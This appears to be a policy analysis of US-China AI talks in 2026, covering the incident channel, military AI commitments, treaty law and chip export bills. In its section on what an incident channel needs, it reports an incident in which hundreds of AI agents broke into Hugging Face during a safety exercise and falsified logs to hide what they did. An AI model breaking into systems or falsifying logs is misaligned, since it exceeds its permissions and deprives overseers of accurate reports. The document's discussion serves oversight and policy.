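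Bessent spent much of the pre-summit talks on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House published a fact sheet on the outcome on Friday 25 September. As quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), it announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for incidents, but the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

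"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Despite its name, the new dialogue is therefore not specifically about the kind of superintelligence that worries MIRI.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

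Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, then set out what the November session might cover. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told it that the two sides left the specific problems for November because they had very little time in September. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account suggests that officials first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen when a government fails to report one. The account also calls for the talks to fit into a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

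The last item is close to what Kratsios had ruled out. The others are practical, and consequences for a missed report would go further than anything in the American announcement. Yuyuan Tantian doesn't speak formally for the government, though, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described the American agenda to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The aim, he said, was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he warned against illusions about the differences between them. According to the Reuters report of the speech in The Straits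 Times, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Chinese coverage was slightly more tentative about the channel. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Bessent hopes to build it together with China. The difference may be only translation, but the tentative wording fits the facts, since two governments can agree to a channel long before it exists. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent didn't say whether it was working.

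Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the limits, sat beside Trump. Even so, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a very friendly meeting, with a public hug at the airport and talks that continued into an unplanned lunch.

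The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

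Trump also promised at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change of position for Trump, but concludes that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

### How the two accounts differ

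The Chinese side describes the same events in different terms. The Chinese names below come from Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Xi's remark comes from the official news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For incidents related to AI |
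| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | No major military operation "without a human being involved" | The two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" |
| Next steps | "Joint guardrails" | More cooperation on AI, and an action plan for stable relations |

The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese media mostly still call it AI. This is probably harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology. The difference over Shenzhen is more serious, because Bessent described a military commitment, while Xi's remark, as Xinhua reported it, is a general principle that could apply to a chatbot or a power grid as well as a missile. In a crisis, Beijing could deny having made the commitment, and Washington would have no text to cite.

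Bessent's wording also varies, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target might break the first version but comply with the second. A human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds can also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

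The Lima promise is much narrower than the Shenzhen understanding, but it is about one specific decision, and both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is vague because it covers so much. It could become more valuable than Lima if officials turned it into a list of operations that need a named officer's approval. Until then, it is best treated as a sign that both leaders like the idea.

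### The session due by November

It isn't clear whether the promised dialogue session took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, so Washington could claim that the leaders' conversation met the deadline. But on 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin still described the next session as set for November.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism, discussing the agenda and who should attend. This account comes from a single report, and neither government is known to have confirmed afterwards that officials met that day or to have announced a result.

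A short delay wouldn't mean much. According to UDN, the original commitment was to hold a session in the fourth quarter, so a December session would still meet it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida. A delay into the new year would be more worrying, because the trade truce reaches a deadline in January and the same officials handle both subjects.

### What an incident channel needs before it works

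To use an incident channel, each government has to find out that something has gone wrong, recognise that it is serious enough to report, and have someone ready to explain it to the other side. This is harder than setting up a phone line. Paul Triolo, the critic of export controls, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then agree on a threshold for warning each other. They would also need technical staff, in their existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

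The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is a good test of these requirements. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack happened on 11–13 July, but the company didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, the American government could not have warned Beijing for a week, because neither it nor OpenAI knew there was anything to warn about.

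Experts would also disagree about whether to report it. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a report, and the attack would clearly meet that test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, officials might not report a break-in that had done little damage so far. A threshold low enough to catch early signs would produce more warnings than anyone could read.

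Delay could be dangerous because a channel makes silence look suspicious. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks at first that there is a 20 per cent chance the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, but after only 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, a warning reduces the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 8 per cent:

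0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

If no warning comes, the chance rises to about 64 per cent:

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64

These numbers are invented, but they show why reporting duties at home should come first. A government that promises to warn its rival and then learns of an accident a week late may be worse off than one that never promised. The calculation also shows that a warning calms the other side only if an attacker would be less likely to send one. If Beijing believed Washington would send the same message whether it was attacking or had suffered an accident, Beijing would learn nothing from the message.

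The two governments might therefore want to include something hard to fake, such as technical records or a way to shut the agent down. But those details could reveal what a secret model can do, or which networks it had entered. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A sensible first version might require only the time of the incident, the systems affected and what the other side should disconnect.

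Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A technical office could handle most of the accidents. But if an incident touched nuclear command systems or something equally critical, she thinks the information should reach both leaders quickly, which requires someone at each end with the authority to wake them. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

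A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. An AI channel run by the two finance teams might avoid that problem, since He and Bessent have their own reasons to keep speaking, but the people answering might know little about AI agents.

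### How much the talks can carry

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has set a goal of limits that would bind both countries, but he doubts they are within reach. According to VOA, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

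The difficulty he describes is the one in the worked example near the start, where the two win-sets don't overlap. It also explains why a friendlier summit wouldn't be enough. Trump and Xi were very warm towards each other in Shenzhen, but neither had a new reason to accept a limit that might lock in the other's advantage.

Triolo's crisis management would require less of the two governments, because each could go on racing and still want to know whether an attack on its hospitals was an accident. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start even smaller, with a conversation in which each country describes the risks it sees and what it can do about them in its own system. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on.

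The talks could hardly fail to meet these low expectations, even if officials exchanged views every quarter for years without making anything safer. A better measure of success would be whether either government changes something at home after a session, for instance by adopting a test that the other side found useful.

The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, has proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would act on the risks through its own rules instead of waiting for a joint agreement. Neither government would have to explain to its public why it trusted the other, and laws already in force would remain if a summit failed. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first and build trust while federal cooperation went slowly.

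Parallel action can't replace mutual constraints, though, because a country that regulates alone can loosen its rules when it falls behind, and the other may not find out. Parallel action works best for precautions that a government would want even if its rival did nothing, such as stopping AI agents from escaping a test, and badly for a slowdown, where each side holds back only because the other does.

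Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, suggests a subject between the two. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could compare their requirements without signing a treaty, and Bessent had already said he expected to discuss pre-release testing. But comparing tests may reveal what a country's models can do, so laboratories and security services would probably want a say in what their officials share.

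The choice between these aims matters less at the start, because a law that makes companies report serious incidents would serve all of them. Such a law is useful as parallel action, the channel can't work without it, and a government that later wanted mutual constraints would need the same information. Either Washington or Beijing can begin without waiting for the other.

### What both governments have accepted

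The measures Washington and Beijing have accepted so far do not restrict their AI companies. The nuclear promise has gone furthest, since both governments put it in writing. They have adopted the incident channel in principle but haven't shown that it works. The United States expects an exchange on testing, and the wider military understanding rests on Bessent's account of a conversation.

Neither government has agreed to slow the development of AI. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models. There is also no sign yet of a deal trading access to chips for cooperation on safety, since Washington tightened the chip rules in the same week that it announced closer safety cooperation.

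Judging by the record, agreement does seem easier when a measure requires no visible sacrifice from the side that is ahead. All four measures meet this condition. A working incident channel would be the first to make that condition hard to meet, because a government would have to admit to its main rival, within hours, that its own technology had got out of control.

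## What a president can promise China: treaty law and chip exports

The United States has so far promised China only what a president can promise alone. Congress did not have to vote on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding. It might well have to vote on a deal that restrained American companies or reopened the chip trade, and Chinese negotiators would want to know whether the next president could withdraw from such a deal.

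### Four forms of promise

| Form | Who approves it | Who can block it | How a successor can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators, if all 100 vote | Usually by giving the notice that the treaty requires |
| Agreement approved by statute | The president and a majority in each chamber | A majority in either chamber, or usually 41 senators | By notice, though laws passed to carry it out stay until Congress repeals them |
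| Executive agreement | The president, using powers he already has | Congress, by passing a contrary law or refusing money, or a court, if he exceeds his powers | By notice, without a vote |
| Political commitment | The president | Congress, if keeping the promise takes a law or money | By announcement, at any time |

Forty-one senators can usually block a bill because the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate. Congress sometimes sets this rule aside for trade agreements by promising a quick vote.

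The Constitution covers how to enter a treaty but not how to leave one. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who had the power. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, also without a Senate vote. So a treaty is much harder to enter than an executive agreement but not much harder to leave. Its main protection is political, because the sixty-seven Senate votes it requires nearly always include many from the other party, whose next president has less reason to withdraw.

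A president cannot always choose the easiest form of agreement, because a 1961 arms control law allows the United States to accept militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons only through a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether a ceiling on AI training would count as such a limit. Senators who disliked the deal would surely argue that it did, since many of them already describe AI as the key to military superiority.

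### What happened to three arms agreements

The Senate never voted on SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, after nearly seven years of talks. Sceptical senators asked how the United States would catch cheating, because the revolution in Iran had just shut the listening posts it used to track Soviet missile tests. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by only 9 votes to 6. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote. The invasion had nothing to do with counting missiles, but it stopped the treaty, and a crisis over Taiwan could do the same to an AI treaty.

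The United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly to the limits in SALT II even though it was never ratified. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he followed it as a political commitment until 1986. An unratified promise can evidently last for years while it suits both sides, particularly if satellites can count the missiles. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so an unratified AI slowdown would probably be more fragile.

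President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment because he had no prospect of winning the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. Forty-seven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton, had warned Tehran in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress gave itself 60 days to review the agreement, but the deal's opponents won only 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to reach a vote on blocking it. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. China was a party to the deal, so its officials already know that a later president can abandon such a commitment.

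New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted longer. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and stayed in force through three changes of American president. But inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The Senate had approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after Obama promised Republicans about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A president who needed votes for an AI deal might have to promise more money for military AI, or tighter chip controls, and either could make Beijing less willing to agree.

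New START also took more than eight months to go from signature to Senate approval. The American lead in AI is about that long, so the balance that negotiators had bargained over might no longer exist by the time senators voted on a slowdown treaty.

### Power over laboratories and data centres

A president has more power over chip exports than over how American laboratories use chips. The Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without congressional approval, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard. Domestically, the Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill government orders first and to provide information. Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order.

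That act probably would not let a president tell companies to stop training, because Congress wrote it to increase industrial production. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Companies with a great deal to lose would sue over a ten-year limit on the whole industry. No federal statute caps training or requires a laboratory to admit Chinese inspectors, so both would need new law unless every company volunteered.

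The nearest thing in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline in November. As Kasanmascheff describes it in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years would have to accept independent on-site assessors with access to internal models and staff. If a company didn't fix a weakness an assessor found, the Commerce Department could, after a hearing, order the company to act. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The assessors would be American and would check safety precautions, so the bill falls far short of a verified slowdown. But it would give a president a legal way, which he now lacks, to find out whether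 American companies were keeping a promise he had made for them.

If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break antitrust law, which can bar competitors from jointly holding back a product. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). States can also set their own AI rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year relied on executive action rather than a statute. A president therefore can't guarantee Beijing a single American standard.

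### Chips for safety

Chip exports are the concession Beijing has asked for since the Geneva talks, and so far a president has been able to grant most of it alone. They are therefore a good test of what Washington can give up.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment says the United States should reject, as it did in 2024, any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. Singer thinks the two governments can now discuss how to test models for extreme risks without such a trade. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. If Chinese researchers already take the danger seriously, Washington would be trading chips for precautions that Beijing has its own reasons to take.

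This argument is persuasive for shared testing, where each side gains from what it learns. It is weaker for a slowdown, because Beijing might agree that the risks are real and still want compensation for letting Washington help set the pace of China's AI development.

A more basic difficulty is that chips are hard to take back. A Chinese company that received 100,000 of them could go on using them for years, even if its government soon dropped its safety commitments. Washington could limit this risk by releasing the chips in instalments, such as 10,000 a month, each after a successful inspection. If China then broke its promise, it would keep at most one batch that it had not earned. Renting would help even more, because the operator of an American-controlled data centre could cut off a Chinese customer the same day.

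The best argument for trading away the controls is that they may be losing their value. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that the controls have slowed China but say they only delay its getting very powerful AI. They want a deal on shared dangers alongside continued competition, but don't propose offering chips in return. If they are right, though, a concession that Beijing badly wants today may be worth little once Huawei can meet China's needs. Selling China American chips would also preserve the option of on-chip monitoring, which Ding worries about losing.

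### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has loosened the controls twice, but neither time in exchange for any known commitment on AI safety. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with the 2023 American limits. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the chip, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, by the measure used in the American rules.

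Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all of them were as powerful as an H100, they would come close to the top of Scher and colleagues' estimate of chips smuggled into China. But none had shipped by May. Nvidia has said the licences attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there.

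China won't give much in return for a concession it hardly uses. Chinese firms may want newer chips, or Beijing may prefer them to buy from Huawei. Either way, to get a serious safety commitment, a president would probably have to offer Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, or the tools for making advanced chips. Congress is trying to bar him from offering either.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

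The administration has moved to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American chip rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the limit. By Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, a cluster of that size could pass their treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. Owners can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between linked sites. An exporter must also be able to show how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't explain, officials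 will presume the exporter knew about the Chinese use.

Exporters now also need licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved buyers. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. It formally ends a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which was part of a larger rule that the administration had already said it would not enforce.

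Because this is a departmental rule, the administration could grant a Chinese company a licence or rewrite the rule. It could therefore offer access to rented computing in negotiations with China, though doing so would hurt it politically.

### The bills in Congress

In December 2025, as officials prepared to license H200 sales, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. In that version, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced chips to China, and Congress could block the sale during that time. The department would have to certify that the sale wouldn't help China's military, leave American buyers short of chips, or harm the American advantage in total computing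 power. Under a strict reading, almost any large sale would fail this last test, because every chip China installs narrows the gap. The bill doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough.

Congress would find it hard to block a licence that the president supports. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never stopped an arms sale through that procedure. It has to pass a joint resolution, and if the president vetoes it, two thirds of both chambers must vote to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the sales went ahead. A president could also veto a resolution against chip sales to China.

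An outright ban would bind the president much more tightly. The House bill would have cancelled every existing licence and forbidden new ones until the administration delivered a national security strategy. A Senate version, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would instead have written Trump's own ban on selling the most advanced chips into law for 18 months and required certifications to Congress before any sale of weaker ones, according to WBIW's July report, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lau and colleagues say a November draft would have made the ban permanent and extended it to remote access. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the version negotiators settled on in early December would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and includes provisions against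 remote access.

If Trump signed an 18-month ban in December 2026, he could allow sales again around June 2028, with seven months left in office. A permanent ban would also bind his successor. Even the 18-month ban would cover most of the period when Kokotajlo expects a deal to be most urgent.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable and make exporters report any that were diverted. Its Senate sponsor is Tom Cotton, who wrote the letter to Tehran. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. Roll Call reported that a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged Congress to drop the measure, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American products. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

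The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give the Commerce Department authority over the rental of computing power, whereas the November rule mostly works through the chips that companies ship or install. In June two House members also proposed requiring American cloud companies to check whether foreign adversaries were using their data centres to train models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

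MATCH would restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply US controls to those countries' companies if the allies didn't restrict sales themselves. It mainly targets older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Chinese chipmakers have pushed these machines to make AI processors, but only about 40 per cent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

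The piece opposes the bill because the machines it would restrict also make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, and because the restrictions would speed up China's own toolmaking. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. The Dutch toolmaker ASML earned 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, so the Dutch government has its own reasons to object. Negotiators have softened the bill slightly. An earlier version would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission.

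### How the bills reached the defence bill

The annual defence bill is the best route for measures like these, because Congress always passes one eventually. The GAIN AI Act would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers, but Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from last year's bill. In July 2026 senators prepared to include Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH in their version, and the Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That month the House passed its own version, which had no comparable chip limits, by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

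A controversy over Nvidia then increased support for the bills. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), and Huang has said he never believed she was. He also told lawmakers that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. His return increased bipartisan pressure for tighter controls.

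On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH in the final defence bill, Eastland reports. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. Remote Access Security was not included, though Overwatch now partly overlaps with it.

Trump would find the package hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said the president needs the defence bill to fund the military and the war with Iran, so he will have to sign almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, gave up to a 65 per cent chance in the same piece that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Scott's approval should raise that estimate.

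### Would a hawk have more room?

Richard Nixon built his career on fighting communism, and in 1972 he went to Beijing to meet Mao. People often say that only a hawk could have done it. Voters can't easily judge whether a foreign deal is safe, so they look at who recommends it. They expect a dove to support a deal whatever its terms, but a hawk's support gives them some reason to think the terms are good. In Putnam's model, a hawk's support would enlarge the American win-set.

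Brundage and Werner make a similar argument without mentioning Nixon. They think Trump's transactional style might make a bargain with Beijing more plausible, because he cares less than earlier presidents about defending a liberal international order, which has long caused friction with China. They also note that he has compared AI to "the rabbit that gets away", which suggests he understands the danger of losing control.

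Trump has some of Nixon's advantages. Republican voters trust him on China, and a Republican senator would have less to fear from voting for his AI treaty than for a Democrat's. But his reputation on China is weakest on chips. In September, while Xi was in Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". The White House answered that it runs the strictest export controls in modern history. Republicans wrote several of the bills that would restrain him, and his support for Huang seems to have helped them.

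Nixon also needed less from Congress. He could visit Beijing, relax a trade embargo and sign a joint communiqué on his own authority, though full diplomatic relations began only in 1979. He didn't ask American companies to stop building their most valuable product. When he needed the Senate's approval for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow in 1972, he won by 88 votes to 2, but many Democrats already favoured arms control. Trump's Democratic opponents want him to be tougher on chips. Republicans will hold 44 Senate seats from January 2027, so even with all their votes, an AI treaty would need 23 Democrats to reach the required two-thirds.

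A hawkish reputation is therefore probably most useful for measures a president can adopt alone, such as the incident channel or a wider military promise. It might also help with a slowdown, if Trump could say he was protecting Americans from a dangerous technology and not doing China a favour. It would help least with a deal that looked like selling China better chips.

### Which deals the bills would leave open

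| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What a president could no longer offer | What it could add to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch | Cleared for the defence bill | Blackwell-class chips and probably remote access to them, for at least 18 months | A believable reason to refuse further concessions |
| Chip Security | Cleared for the defence bill | Very little | A better record of where American chips are |
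| Remote Access Security | Passed by the House, and not among the three cleared | Very little, since officials could still grant licences | A clearer power to cut off or restore rented computing |
| MATCH | Cleared for the defence bill in a softer form | Most advanced chipmaking tools | More pressure on Beijing, if allies cooperate |

Overwatch would narrow the range of possible deals the most. Trump says he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would constrain him only if he changed his mind, as he did on both the H20 and the H200. The remote-access provisions may harm a future deal more than the sales ban. Washington could withdraw rented computing more easily than any other concession if Beijing cheated, so it is the safest one to trade for a safety commitment. Congress has good reasons to close the loophole while China gives nothing in return, but a law without exceptions would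 also prevent a president from offering remote access in exchange for a worthwhile commitment.

The Remote Access Security Act would have nearly the opposite effect, although the same lawmakers tend to support both bills. It would give the executive a new discretionary power, and a negotiator could offer to limit its use.

The Chip Security Act would expand what a president can promise China more than it would restrict it, because any limit on training depends on knowing where the chips are. Tracking would help with future shipments, but not with smuggled chips already in China or chips that Huawei makes. Beijing would also have to believe that a device meant to catch smugglers couldn't be used to spy on or disable its data centres.

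The effect of MATCH is harder to predict. If the allies went along, China would lose more without a deal, which should make it more willing to bargain. But a president who wanted to let China buy the tools again might need Congress to change the law and the Dutch and Japanese governments to change theirs. If Chinese toolmakers caught up first, Washington would have nothing left to offer.

Firm laws give American negotiators some of the bargaining strength that Putnam found in the Panama Canal talks. Under such a law, a president could truthfully tell Xi that he has no power to allow Blackwell sales. That would help him refuse a Chinese demand, but it wouldn't help him get a safety commitment unless he had something else to offer.

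Congress could ban chip exports and still leave room for a deal by letting the president lift the ban if China met stated conditions. Similarly, the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration but allowed the president to waive the penalty. The Soviet Union cancelled a trade agreement in protest, while China received the waiver every year from 1980 until Congress made its trade status permanent. If a waiver were tied to inspections of data centres, Beijing would know what it had to do and that the president could lift the ban in return. The House version of Overwatch has no such waiver. Its temporary ban would end after officials sent Congress a strategy, whatever China did.

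## The American campaign to pace AI development and its opponents

The chip bills are meant to slow China's AI development. In 2026 people inside the American AI companies began a campaign to slow their own industry as well. By the end of the year it had supporters in Congress and among the leaders of most of those companies, but it had not persuaded the president.

### A letter from the laboratories

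According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

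The letter's signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they described the dangers only in general terms. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi defends this vagueness, arguing that people who disagree about how bad the risks are, or when to act, can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, calls the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He complains that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean an AI that breaks out of a test or one that replaces humanity. The signers want a slowdown to be possible, but it is unclear from the letter how many of them would accept one.

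Senior signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Zvi quotes a count from the first evening of 546 names from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of the staff LinkedIn listed there), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). Support was therefore much stronger among leading scientists than among employees in general, and xAI was conspicuously absent.

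Putnam counts an industry's cooperation as part of ratification, and a slowdown would depend heavily on these companies' researchers. Their support removes one likely source of resistance, but it isn't evidence of what investors would accept.

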